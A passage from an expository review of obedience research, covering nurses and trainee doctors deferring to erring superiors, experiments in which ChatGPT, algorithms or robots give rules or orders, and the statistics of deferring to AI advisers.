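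Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that when the researchers described the same situation to other nurses, 31 of 33 (about 94%) said they would not comply. In the experiment, about 5% of nurses refused. This gap is much larger than the one between the intentions of Swiss oncology staff and the recollections of airline crews, and both figures come from nurses responding to the same scripted order. It is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would speak up.

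The nurses' explanations suggest that they failed to challenge the order for different reasons. According to Simply Psychology, about half of those who complied had noticed the overdose but deferred to the doctor's expertise, assuming that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The rest had not noticed it, so the 95% obedience rate overstates how many nurses knowingly gave in to a superior. Nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone disobeyed, which is a reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

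Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the study with several changes. The drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, the caller used the name of a real doctor from the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to one another. Only 2 of 18 nurses complied, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student notes. In the cost-benefit rule, knowing the drug raises p, the nurse's confidence that the order is wrong. A colleague who agrees raises p further and makes objecting less lonely. Because the study changed all of this at once, eleven years after Hofling's, nobody can say which change mattered most. It does show that Hofling's figure doesn't hold in all conditions, since most nurses refused when they could recognise the mistake and check it with someone, even though the formal difference in rank was the same.

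### Simulated emergencies

Modern studies mostly use medical simulators, where staff treat a mannequin or an actor in a realistic operating theatre. The person in charge follows a script that contains mistakes. The staff know that no patient is in danger, but they usually don't know that the mistakes are deliberate.

In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, Sydor, Bould, Naik and colleagues (2013) gave 49 trainee anaesthetists in Canada an unusually clear case. The patient, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused blood transfusions under any circumstances, but during a crisis the senior anaesthetist told the trainee to give blood. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to one of two teams. Wong (2015) explains in *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room* that members of one team were formal and impersonal with each other, while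 members of the other were informal and friendly.

Most trainees complied with the order, and most did not question it even in the friendly team. This is stronger evidence of an effect of rank than Hofling's study, because the senior doctor's expertise was largely irrelevant. A consultant may know far more about blood loss than a trainee, but both could read the patient's written refusal. Some trainees may still have thought that an emergency changed the rules, or that the consultant had settled the matter with the patient.

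The researchers used the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Score to measure how strongly each trainee objected. "Advocacy" means stating a concern, and "inquiry" means asking about the other person's reasoning. Saying nothing scores 1, a vague or indirect remark scores 2, and a single question or statement of concern with no further discussion scores about 3. Trainees score higher if they persist, especially if they combine advocacy and inquiry, as in "This patient has refused blood, and I'm worried that we're about to give it. What makes you think we can?" The typical score was no higher in the friendly team. Final-year trainees scored higher than second-year trainees, who typically asked one question or made one statement.

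In *Power and conflict* (Friedman, Hayter, Everett and colleagues, 2015), 34 trainees helped a consultant with a patient whose airway was in danger, and the consultant made four clearly wrong decisions. For some trainees he was strict and dismissive of others, and for the rest he was open and inclusive. Each trainee was given their best score from the four opportunities to challenge him. The median was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the inclusive one. The p-value for this difference was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

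The consultant's manner may have made a difference. The middle half of the scores ran from 2.2 to 4.0 in the strict group and from 3.0 to 4.5 in the inclusive group. At least one trainee with the strict consultant said nothing useful at any of the four opportunities, while nobody with the inclusive consultant had a best score below 2.5. More importantly, both medians were low. Even with an approachable consultant and four chances, a typical trainee's best effort was little more than a single question or remark about a decision that could kill the patient.

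In *Gender, power and leadership*, Pattni, Bould, Hayter and colleagues (2017) varied the superior's gender while keeping the role the same. They randomly paired respiratory therapists with a male or a female anaesthetist during a similar emergency.

### Speaking later, but not less often

In a Swiss study, *Nurses' voice*, Krenz, Burtscher and colleagues (2020) filmed 78 nurses and doctors in 39 simulated emergencies and recorded everything the nurses said. The simulations included no scripted mistake by a superior. Teams usually began with two nurses, or a nurse and a resident (a doctor in specialist training), and more senior doctors joined as the patient got worse. The researchers treated each new combination of people as a separate phase. They measured hierarchy in each phase by adding 0 points for each nurse, 1 for each resident and 2 for each consultant.

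Hierarchy had no significant effect on how often nurses voiced a suggestion, problem, opinion or doubt. But for each extra point of hierarchy, nurses took about 30 seconds longer to first speak. The arrival of a consultant would therefore predict a delay of about a minute, which can matter a great deal in a cardiac arrest. Nurses also took longer to speak when one person gave most of the directions.

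The delay may have little to do with deference. The hierarchy score rises with every doctor who enters, so it measures crowding as well as rank, and two residents score the same as one consultant. In a room with more doctors, a nurse may wait because other people are talking. Consultants also tended to arrive when something had gone wrong and the nurses had more to do. Nurses said nothing in 28 of the 81 phases, and for those phases the researchers recorded the full length as the delay.

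The finding about frequency has a different weakness, which is that Krenz and colleagues, like the researchers who surveyed restaurant staff, counted ordinary suggestions along with doubts about a superior's actions. A nurse who offered equipment five times and never mentioned a wrong dose would count as speaking up often. The type of emergency also affected the count much more visibly than hierarchy did, with an average of 5.9 contributions per phase in the first scenario and 1.3 in the fourth. The scenarios always ran in the same order, so the nurses may have been tired by the fourth.

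### Separating rank from expertise

Psychologists can separate the influence of expertise from that of rank with a "judge-adviser" task. One person, the judge, estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then hears an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The adviser has no power over the judge, who is free to ignore the advice. Researchers commonly measure its influence as

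weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the judge first says 100, the adviser says 200 and the judge settles on 130, the weight is 30/100, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it completely. If the weight rises when researchers describe the same adviser as an expert, perceived expertise must be responsible, because the description doesn't give the adviser the right to give orders.

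In *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) used the same task to test how power affects the judge. In two experiments, they made some participants feel more powerful than others. The powerful participants gave less weight to advice, apparently because they were more confident in their first answers. In one of the experiments, their final answers were also less accurate. The researchers found a similar pattern among working professionals, whose colleagues rated their willingness to take advice.

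These results concern q, the chance that others will heed an objection. Employees who say it is futile to speak up to a boss may be partly right, since power seems to make people worse listeners even when the adviser has useful information. Sniezek and Van Swol (2001) found in *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* that judges were more inclined to follow advisers who expressed confidence. A junior who phrases an objection as a timid question may therefore make it easier to ignore. But these tasks involve strangers, low stakes and advice that the judge expects to receive. A surgeon who hears an unrequested correction in front of colleagues may react differently.

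In hospital simulations, the role of supervisor can be enough to make trainees defer. Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022), in *Facing hierarchy*, studied eight Canadian residents in their third or fourth year of obstetrics training. In the simulation, the baby's heart rate showed that an urgent caesarean was needed, but the supervising doctor did nothing. The supervisor was played by a fifth-year resident, whom the participants knew as a colleague only a year or two ahead of them. One participant still explained her silence by saying that "at the end she's a staff", meaning a fully qualified doctor. Participants may have been acting out what they would do with a real supervisor, but the actual gap in expertise was small.

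### Indirect challenges

Garber and colleagues interviewed the eight residents afterwards and found three ways of dealing with the supervisor. Some only reported the facts, such as the baby's heart rate, and left the supervisor to decide what they meant. Others arranged the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right conclusion without anyone pointing out the mistake. One of these residents avoided phrases as explicit as "this baby might die". A few were ready to confront the supervisor openly or start moving the patient to the operating theatre.

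The residents said they held back out of both doubt and fear. One thought "maybe it's because I'm actually wrong", and another worried about getting a job. They also found ways to feel better about giving in. Some decided the case was less urgent than it had seemed, and others felt that once they had passed on the information, the supervisor was responsible for the outcome. In interviews after the transfusion experiment, a trainee who had hung the bag of blood likewise maintained that someone else had made the decision. This is close to what Milgram meant by an agentic state, though people may think of this explanation only afterwards, as an excuse.

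Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) studied indirect challenges on a larger scale in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*. In 13 simulations with 39 participants, obstetricians deliberately made five errors of judgment or professionalism, such as asking for an unsafe drug or leaving during a crisis. The residents, nurses, midwives and family doctors very rarely challenged them directly. They often went along with the error or hinted at the problem by pretending to need teaching, saying they felt uncomfortable doing a procedure, or reading out a worrying measurement without comment. One obstetrician described a nurse who silently prepared the paperwork for a caesarean.

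One participant called a direct challenge "insubordination". Participants also said they avoided direct challenges partly because the patient was awake, and they thought open disagreement would frighten her and make the team look incompetent. This concern doesn't arise when the patient is unconscious in an operating theatre, so results from anaesthesia may not apply to a labour ward, or vice versa.

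The modified Advocacy-Inquiry Score measures the form of a challenge, not its effect, so even a hint that works gets little credit. A nurse who asks, "Do you want the haemorrhage kit?" may get a 2 or a 3 even if the doctor immediately realises what he has forgotten, while a clear objection that he ignores would get a 5. In most of these simulations the effect can't be measured, because the senior doctor is scripted to persist. Low scores therefore show that juniors rarely confront seniors, but not how often they influence them.

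Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals should teach senior doctors to recognise hints as well as teaching juniors to be blunt. The obstetricians in the study came to appreciate the hints, but this supports the suggestion less than it seems to. They already knew about the errors, having made them on purpose, and the lack of direct challenges at first surprised and unsettled them. They understood many of the hints as challenges only during the discussion afterwards. A doctor who makes a real mistake while tired or concentrating on something else has no such help. Several participants acknowledged the risk that hints would be missed, and one nurse recalled a real case in which the team "wasn't picking up on the cues of questioning".

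Some evidence suggests that directness gets more attention. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia* describes a simulation study whose researchers thought that combining a clear statement with a question was among the effective ways to get the consultant's attention. But the consultant was working with the researchers, so his reactions may differ from those of a doctor who believes he is right.

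### Why a friendlier leader changed so little

Surveys link open managers and psychological safety to speaking up, yet friendliness made little measurable difference in the two experiments that varied it. One reason is that the experiments were small. If Friedman's 34 trainees were split evenly, each group had 17 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the inclusive manner is so effective that the average trainee in that group outdoes about five in six of those in the strict group. With the 49 trainees in the transfusion study, the figure is still about four in five. The surveys that Frazier and colleagues pooled show a much weaker link, which would be easy to miss in samples this small, so the experiments and the surveys do not really contradict each other.

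The friendliness was also brief. The trainees in the transfusion study had never met the consultant, as Wong notes, and they could learn little in a few pleasant minutes about how the consultant would react to a correction. Teams presumably develop psychological safety by watching what happens when people object. The consultant was supposedly a new member of staff whom the trainees would soon work with, so they had a reason to be careful, and they had no past experience of the consultant to reassure them.

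Familiarity alone does not solve the problem, though. *Äußern Assistenzärzte und Pflegekräfte sicherheitsrelevante Bedenken?* (*Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?*), a German study by St.Pierre, Scholler and colleagues (2012), used senior doctors whom the participants already knew. When participants could resolve the conflict without speaking, 65% did so and 35% voiced an opinion, according to the result quoted in The Human Diver's *Authority Gradient* (2016). The study had no comparison with unfamiliar doctors, so familiarity may still have helped somewhat.

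Friendliness may also be the wrong thing to vary. A friendly consultant can still give the impression that the decision is final, and a trainee may be reluctant to spoil a good atmosphere. Milgram's experimenter was mostly polite, and his politeness seems to have kept people from quitting. Being friendly is also different from asking for objections. Krenz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Weiss and colleagues in which leaders who used inclusive language, such as "we", got more contributions from their teams. A trainee who thinks the consultant probably knows best, or won't listen, has little reason to object, however friendly the consultant is.

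Trainees may also have learned to respect hierarchy long before the simulation. In the interviews after the transfusion study, one said it was "embedded into you from day one of medical training", and others described punishments for small departures from a consultant's preferences. If trainees have spent years learning that objecting is dangerous, one friendly scenario is unlikely to change that. But the final-year trainees, who had spent longest in that culture, challenged the order more effectively than the second-years. They probably knew more medicine and were more confident, and they may have felt more like the consultant's colleagues because they were close to qualifying.

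## Experiments in which an AI system sets rules or supervises

The superiors in Milgram's laboratory and in the hospital simulations were all people, but other researchers have put a chatbot, an algorithm or a robot in charge. Most of their experiments measure whether people follow the machine's instructions, and few measure whether people speak up to challenge it.

### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

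*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people would obey a rule that cost them money and served no purpose. The 977 American participants each saw twenty 10-cent coins on a screen. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus. That took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Participants knew they could stop at any time. Breaking the rule harmed no one and was not punished.

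The researchers told 487 participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the other 490 that a user of Prolific, the website through which they had all joined the study, had chosen it. Both statements had some basis, since ChatGPT answered yes 45 of the 100 times the researchers asked whether it would impose the rule, and 28% of 291 Prolific users had answered yes in an earlier study.

Suri and colleagues predicted that more people would obey the human, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's. Because a study can be too small to detect a real difference, they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The data ruled out a gap as large as their limit, which they set at 6.7 percentage points in either direction, but a gap of three or four points is still possible.

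The human in the comparison was an anonymous stranger without any rank, so this result doesn't show that an AI system has as much authority as a boss. But rank may hardly matter in this task. In earlier studies with the same coins, about 58% of people obeyed a rule from the experimenter, who has some standing, and 55% obeyed one from another Prolific user. People seem to have responded more to the existence of a rule than to who made it. Roughly a third of the participants in the ChatGPT study said they would follow the rule no matter how few other people did.

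Suri and colleagues also asked participants how close they felt to ChatGPT and to a fellow Prolific user, on a scale from 1 to 11. The averages were 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for the Prolific user. Closeness to the rule-setter did not significantly predict who followed the rule, but it did predict answers to some further questions about whether participants would follow the rule if a certain share of other people followed it or disapproved of breaking it. In those answers, each extra point of closeness was associated with about two percentage points more compliance. For example, if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 51% of those who felt relatively close to ChatGPT said they would still follow it, compared with 37% of the rest.

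People who felt closer to the rule-setter also believed more strongly that people should follow rules of this kind, so closeness may not be the reason they complied more. Even if it was, the difference between the two averages would reduce compliance with ChatGPT by only three or four points, an effect too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

### Orders and advice from an AI boss

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, in which people followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than when they came from a human supervisor. The gap depended partly on participants' age and on how readily they usually comply without objecting. In the first experiment, people followed the AI supervisor less partly because they attributed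 less of a mind to it. In the fourth, participants had a financial incentive and still followed the AI supervisor less.

People are less inclined to follow both unethical orders and ethical advice from an AI boss than from a human one, so having an AI boss does not seem to make them more ethical in general. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in China, with 1,642 participants including those in pilot studies. Participants imagined working under either a human manager or an algorithm that evaluated their performance. They said how much they would give to a good cause, read an email in which the supervisor recommended a particular amount, and then gave a final answer.

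The researchers measured compliance with the weight-of-advice formula, in which 0 means ignoring the recommendation and 1 means adopting it completely. These are the averages from four of the experiments:

| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering 416 hours a year for the environment | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Walking 14,000 steps a day for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
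| Giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan of the same bonus towards surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that a random participant with a human boss would comply more than a random participant with an AI boss about 60% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

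The first result is shaky. It barely reached statistical significance, and it fell just short once the researchers allowed for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Scores in the AI group also varied almost three times as much as those in the human group. The formula can produce extreme values when someone's first answer is close to the recommendation. A person who planned 410 hours, then reduced this to 400, would score (400 − 410) / (416 − 410), or about −1.7, for a change of only ten hours. A few such scores can shift an average considerably. The other experiments used different causes and found gaps of a similar size, so extreme scores are less likely to explain all the results.

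Ignoring the advice may have been reasonable. Volunteering for 416 hours means giving up eight hours every weekend of the year, and the participants had good reason to think that was too much. These experiments measure how strongly a supervisor's suggestion influences people, whether or not the suggestion is sensible.

### Why the AI boss had less influence

Xu and colleagues thought that people comply partly because of evaluation apprehension, the worry about how others will judge them, and that an algorithm causes less of it. In the experiment about the team member in hardship, participants rated statements such as one about the supervisor looking down on them if they performed badly. Their apprehension averaged 4.25 out of 7 with a human supervisor and 3.83 with an AI supervisor. The difference accounted for only about a ninth of the gap in compliance, compared with roughly two fifths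 in the experiment about the sick child. Participants answered these questions after deciding how much to give, so some may have inferred how worried they were from that decision.

Another of the experiments is more convincing because it varied what the supervisor evaluated. Participants considered giving part of a bonus to earthquake relief. Half read that the supervisor's report on them would cover the donation, and the other half read that it would cover only their work. When the report covered the donation, compliance averaged 0.72 with the human supervisor and 0.50 with the AI supervisor. When it covered only their work, compliance averaged 0.26 and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of supervisor.

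People gave more when a person or an algorithm was going to evaluate the gift, and the effect was larger when the evaluator was a person. But a boss's evaluation can affect pay and promotion as well as pride, so the experiment shows that being evaluated increases compliance, but not whether people feared the supervisor's low opinion or its practical consequences.

Evidence from China gives mixed support to Lanz and colleagues' explanation that people attribute less of a mind to AI supervisors. Participants did see much less of a mind in the algorithm, rating it 4.24 out of 7 on average, against 5.87 for the human. But overall ratings of mind did not explain the difference in compliance. Only the supervisor's apparent ability to think, plan and communicate explained part of it, mainly because of communication. An order to do wrong may affect people differently from a request to give to charity.

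### Instructions to cheat

The experiments with supervisors found a difference between human and machine, but the coins experiment did not. The supervisors had rank and also asked for something morally good or bad, so either could explain the difference. *Corrupted by algorithms* (2023) helps separate these explanations because it tested moral advice from sources without rank. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a human or a language-processing program had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect from either source. Knowing the source did not change these results. This fits the idea that people treat humans and machines much alike when neither is their superior, and that rank adds more to a human's influence than to a machine's. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

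The results also show that obedience is hard to recognise when people are tempted to do what the instructions say. Someone who wants to cheat and is glad of an excuse would look just like someone who gave in to an authority. In the coins task, obeying was costly, so it is much clearer that people were responding to the rule.

The same difficulty affects *When Humans Obey AI*, which presents a questionnaire called the Obedience to AI Scale. Its ten items measure how far people regard AI systems as legitimate authorities and how far they defer to AI directives. Six studies with 972 participants were used to develop and test it. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Participants who scored higher on the scale cheated more.

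High scorers tended to think less critically when using AI and to see it as more humanlike, as one might expect of people who defer to it. But they also tended to be less agreeable and to score higher on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers propose that some people obey AI out of submissiveness and others out of a wish to dominate or exploit people. Those in the second group might have cheated without being told to, so although the scale can predict who will cheat when a chatbot tells them to, it can't show how much of the cheating the chatbot caused.

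### Robots as experimenters

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) replaced Milgram's experimenter with a robot. Twenty people took orders from the robot and another twenty from a professor, and the procedure stopped at 150 volts. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 90% of each group pressed all ten buttons. The two people who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

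These matching figures are weaker evidence than they look. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference only if the robot had reduced obedience from 90% to about 50% or less. As in Milgram's experiments, participants may also have continued because they trusted the university, regardless of who gave the orders.

Robots have been less successful at keeping people at boring work. In an experiment by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo (2025), as described by SWPS University, people were asked to change the extensions of computer files while either a human or a humanoid robot, Pepper, supervised them. If a participant paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to go on. About 75% obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably, so the obedience rates alone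 would not be very persuasive.

People changed 355 files on average under the human and 224 under the robot. The average time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 seconds under the robot, a much bigger difference than the file counts would suggest, perhaps because a few people almost stopped working. Working slowly is a form of resistance that doesn't show up in a count of who obeyed and who refused.

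Other experiments with tedious tasks also found that people obeyed robots, but less than they obeyed humans. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that in a University of Manitoba study, 46% of participants kept renaming files for 80 minutes for a small, childlike robot, even after indicating that they wanted to quit. With a human experimenter, 86% kept going. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two experiments in which participants searched images while a coach urged them to keep practising whenever they asked to stop. They continued for up to 11 minutes when the coach was a robot, and for longer when it was a human. The second experiment found this even among people from a culture with a strict chain of command.

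The robots may have had less authority because a robot that recites set phrases is less persuasive than a person who can respond to what someone says, and fear may have had little to do with it. Most of these robots were also far worse at conversation than current chatbots, so the gap may not be the same size today.

### Speaking up to an algorithm

In three experiments reported in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked people in China to imagine working for either a human manager or an algorithm called Leaoid. In the first and third experiments, the scenarios stated that this leader controlled matters such as workload, performance reviews and pay. Participants imagined that they saw room for improvement in how the leader ran things and that the leader asked for opinions. They then rated their willingness to speak up from 1 to 9.

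| What the comments were about | Algorithm | Human | Variation explained by type of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, driving and sales work (186 people) | 7.13 | 6.70 | 3.8% |
| A plan for dividing up work (99 people) | 7.15 | 6.26 | 12.4% |
| A plan for ending conflict in a team (99 people) | 6.96 | 6.63 | 0.2% |
| An investment plan (453 people) | 7.26 | 6.96 | 1.2% |

The last column gives the share of the variation in willingness to speak up that the type of leader explained, after the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. People were significantly more willing to speak up to the algorithm in every case except the plan for ending conflict. Wang and colleagues class that plan as an emotional task and the division of work as a cognitive one. The largest effect came from one of the smaller groups, and the biggest experiment found a much smaller effect, so the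 true effect for cognitive tasks is probably well below 12%.

In the investment plan experiment, participants also rated the algorithm as fairer than the human (7.53 against 7.05) and felt psychologically safer with it (7.11 against 6.59). The statistical analysis was consistent with people seeing the algorithm as fairer, which makes them feel safer and so speak up more. Fairness had no separate link with speaking up once the researchers included safety. But participants rated fairness and safety on the same form as their willingness to speak up, and after rating that willingness, which may have inflated the links, as in the surveys of human teams.

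Wang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm lost its advantage in emotional tasks because people doubted that it could deal with conflict and thought speaking up would be useless. This is plausible, but harder to accept because they had already adjusted the results for participants' answers about how well the leader could handle their comments. If these doubts were the whole explanation, the adjustment should have removed most of the difference between the two tasks. However, a single question may not have captured the doubts well.

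The adjustment also limits how far the results apply to real workplaces. It holds q, the chance that others will heed the objection, roughly constant in the cost-benefit rule for speaking, and leaves the effect of c, what the speaker stands to lose. A worker may feel perfectly safe complaining but not bother because they think an algorithm will ignore every complaint.

The invitation to comment probably matters even more, because asking for opinions removes much of the risk of giving them. Average willingness to give an opinion was above 6 out of 9 even with the human manager. The trainee anaesthetists in the hospital simulations were not invited to comment. The manager scenarios also involved plans that could be improved, and none tested whether people would tell an algorithm that it had made a dangerous error.

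### Trust in AI managers

Li and Bitterly, two management researchers in Hong Kong, found that people trusted AI managers less than human managers even when both made the same decisions. They interviewed 20 food-delivery workers in China and surveyed 400 more. They also asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring.

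The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of perceived benevolence, meaning that workers did not believe an AI system cared about them. In further studies with more than 1,500 American employees, the gap was larger when people wanted emotional support and smaller for practical matters such as routine time-off requests. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference between emotional and cognitive tasks, although one team measured trust and the other measured willingness to speak up.

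In the coins experiment, by contrast, participants trusted the AI and human rule-setters almost equally, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.83 out of 5. The human rule-setter was a stranger who, like the AI, had no reason to care about the participants. People may expect a good human manager to look after them, but not expect this of a stranger or a machine.

Half of the delivery workers in the survey answered only to an algorithm, which could fine them, suspend their accounts and end their employment. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who corrected unfair assignments and helped them contest penalties. Workers trusted the combined system more when they could see the managers intervene. The survey did not assign workers to the two groups at random, so other differences between the jobs may have contributed to this result. Still, it suggests why an algorithm's lack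 of feelings might not reassure someone who works for it, since a rider who loses a day's pay to a mistaken fine needs someone who can cancel it.

### Fear of judgement as a single explanation

The experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues seem to contradict each other, since one set shows people resisting an AI boss and the other shows them engaging with it more. A single cause could explain both results. If people worry less about how an algorithm judges them, they have less reason to comply to make a good impression and less reason to hide their disagreement. In the cost-benefit rule, this lowers c, which makes both refusing and objecting easier.

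This account also fits the coins experiment, where participants had no continuing relationship with either rule-setter and so had little reason to fear its judgement. It fits the tedious tasks too, if quitting is more embarrassing in front of a person than in front of a robot.

A low opinion of AI could produce the same results, however, because people who think an algorithm knows less than a manager would follow its advice less and correct it more often. Xu and colleagues' experiment about walking for charity provides some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. The gap remained, just at the edge of significance, after they allowed for how reasonable participants found the advice. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiments also rated the algorithm as fairer, which does not fit well with a generally low opinion of it. Fear of judgement therefore seems to be part of the explanation,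 but it accounted for only a small share of the gap in one of the Chinese experiments, so other causes could account for much of the rest.

The account also implies that people should obey a more humanlike machine more, since they would care more about its opinion. The evidence is inconsistent. Xu and colleagues gave one algorithm the name Archie and had it introduce itself in the first person as the department manager. Compliance averaged 0.62 with Archie, 0.42 with an algorithm described impersonally and 0.72 with a human. The estimated gap between human and AI supervisors was 0.30 among people with a weak tendency to see human qualities in machines and 0.19 among those with a strong tendency. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two gaps differ, so Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the gap disappears among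 people with a strong tendency.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports that people may like a personable AI system more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. In the experiments with coaches, it made little difference how humanlike the robot was. A friendly manner could make people care more about a machine's opinion but also make the machine seem less authoritative, and different experiments might detect one effect or the other.

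The fear is probably partly social, such as embarrassment or the thought that the boss will hold a grudge, and partly practical, such as the fear of losing pay or a job. A machine should reduce the social part, but it may not reduce the practical part if it has power over pay or jobs. In the earthquake experiment, compliance with the AI supervisor when the donation counted towards the evaluation was higher than the average when it did not. An employee may also suspect that a human manager will read whatever they tell the software.

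### Imagined bosses and real ones

All the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues asked people about imagined jobs, and Hofling's study of nurses showed how badly answers about imagined situations can predict what people do. Comparing two versions of the same scenario solves this problem only if the wish to look good affects answers to both equally, and it may not. Some people may especially dislike the idea of taking orders from a machine and say they would ignore the orders, but follow them at work because that is easier. Few participants are likely to have had an algorithm as their only boss, so many may have answered from a general idea of machines as fair and unfeeling.

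The evidence from actual behaviour is more varied. People gave up money to follow a rule from ChatGPT as often as to follow one from a stranger, and they pressed as many buttons for a robot as for a professor. But they did less tedious work for robots than for humans, and in Lanz and colleagues' experiment with a financial incentive, they followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human. An AI system in charge therefore probably has somewhat less influence than a human in charge, but its influence can still be considerable.

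There is much less evidence of people speaking up to a machine in charge. The Manitoba study comes closest, because some participants argued with the robot that told them to keep renaming files. According to IEEE Spectrum, they still obeyed it, often reluctantly. Many of Milgram's participants also protested and then obeyed.

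## Experiments in which an AI adviser is wrong

People can usually ignore an AI adviser without penalty, because it only offers an opinion, whereas an AI boss has some standing to give instructions. When people follow an adviser's bad advice anyway, it is most likely because they doubt their own judgment (a low p in the cost-benefit rule) or don't want to bother checking.

### How much deference is too much

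Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still be a sensible choice. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and an AI system does so 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

- The person is right and the AI is wrong: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
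- The person is wrong and the AI is right: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

The person and the AI therefore disagree on 34% of questions, and the AI is right in 79% of those disagreements (0.27/0.34). Someone who knows only these averages should follow the AI every time. An experimenter who showed this person only the AI's mistakes would record complete deference, even though following the AI was a good policy.

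It can still be right to challenge an AI system when it would be foolish to override it. The AI is wrong in 0.07/0.34, or about 21%, of disagreements, so if a wrong answer costs £1,000, following the AI in a disagreement carries an expected loss of about £206. A check that reveals the truth is worth making if it costs less than that.

In practice, errors often overlap. A radiologist and an AI system may both miss a tumour because the scan is blurred. If w is the share of questions that both get wrong, the AI alone is right on 30% − w of questions and the person alone on 10% − w. Independent errors make w 3%. A larger overlap changes the results like this:

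| Both wrong (w) | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34% | 79% | 5% |
| 6% | 28% | 86% | 8% |
| 8% | 24% | 92% | 11% |

When a person and an AI tend to err on the same cases, the case for following the AI in a disagreement is stronger, but their agreement is less reassuring. In the last row, a person who always follows the AI is wrong in 8% of disagreements and 11% of agreements, so a hospital that double-checked only the disagreements would skip the cases with the higher error rate.

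### Two theories of deference

Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once a more reliable source has given its verdict. *Preemptionism*, associated with Zagzebski, is the view that the verdict should replace those reasons. The *total evidence* view is that people should add the verdict to their own reasons, possibly giving it a lot of weight. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI and defends the second.

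The main argument for preemptionism is that if a source has a better track record than you do, mixing in your own opinion will tend to make you less accurate. In the example above, always following the AI gives 90% accuracy, while following it in a random three quarters of disagreements gives 85%.

Lange replies that even a very reliable system may lack information that the user has, and that its good record can lead users to assume it has taken everything into account. AI systems also rarely hesitate or show other signs that a case is beyond their ability. If a doctor abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict, she no longer understands the diagnosis she is giving.

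Lange's rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference when the question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. The catheter Adam Hart noticed in the emergency department is an example of the last. A preemptionist could probably accept the first three, because they are reasons to doubt that the system is an authority on the question.

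Whether people gain from continuing to weigh their own evidence depends on how well they can tell when they know better than the AI, so Lange's rule requires that ability. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time is right on 97% of one quarter of the questions and 61% of the rest, while the AI is right on 90% of both. If they trust their own answer only on the first quarter, they will be right 92% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. An overconfident person who also rejects the AI's answer on another quarter of the questions will be right only 84.5% of the time.

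### Doctors who received wrong suggestions

In an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, radiologists often could not tell when an AI adviser was wrong. The 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for every scan. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

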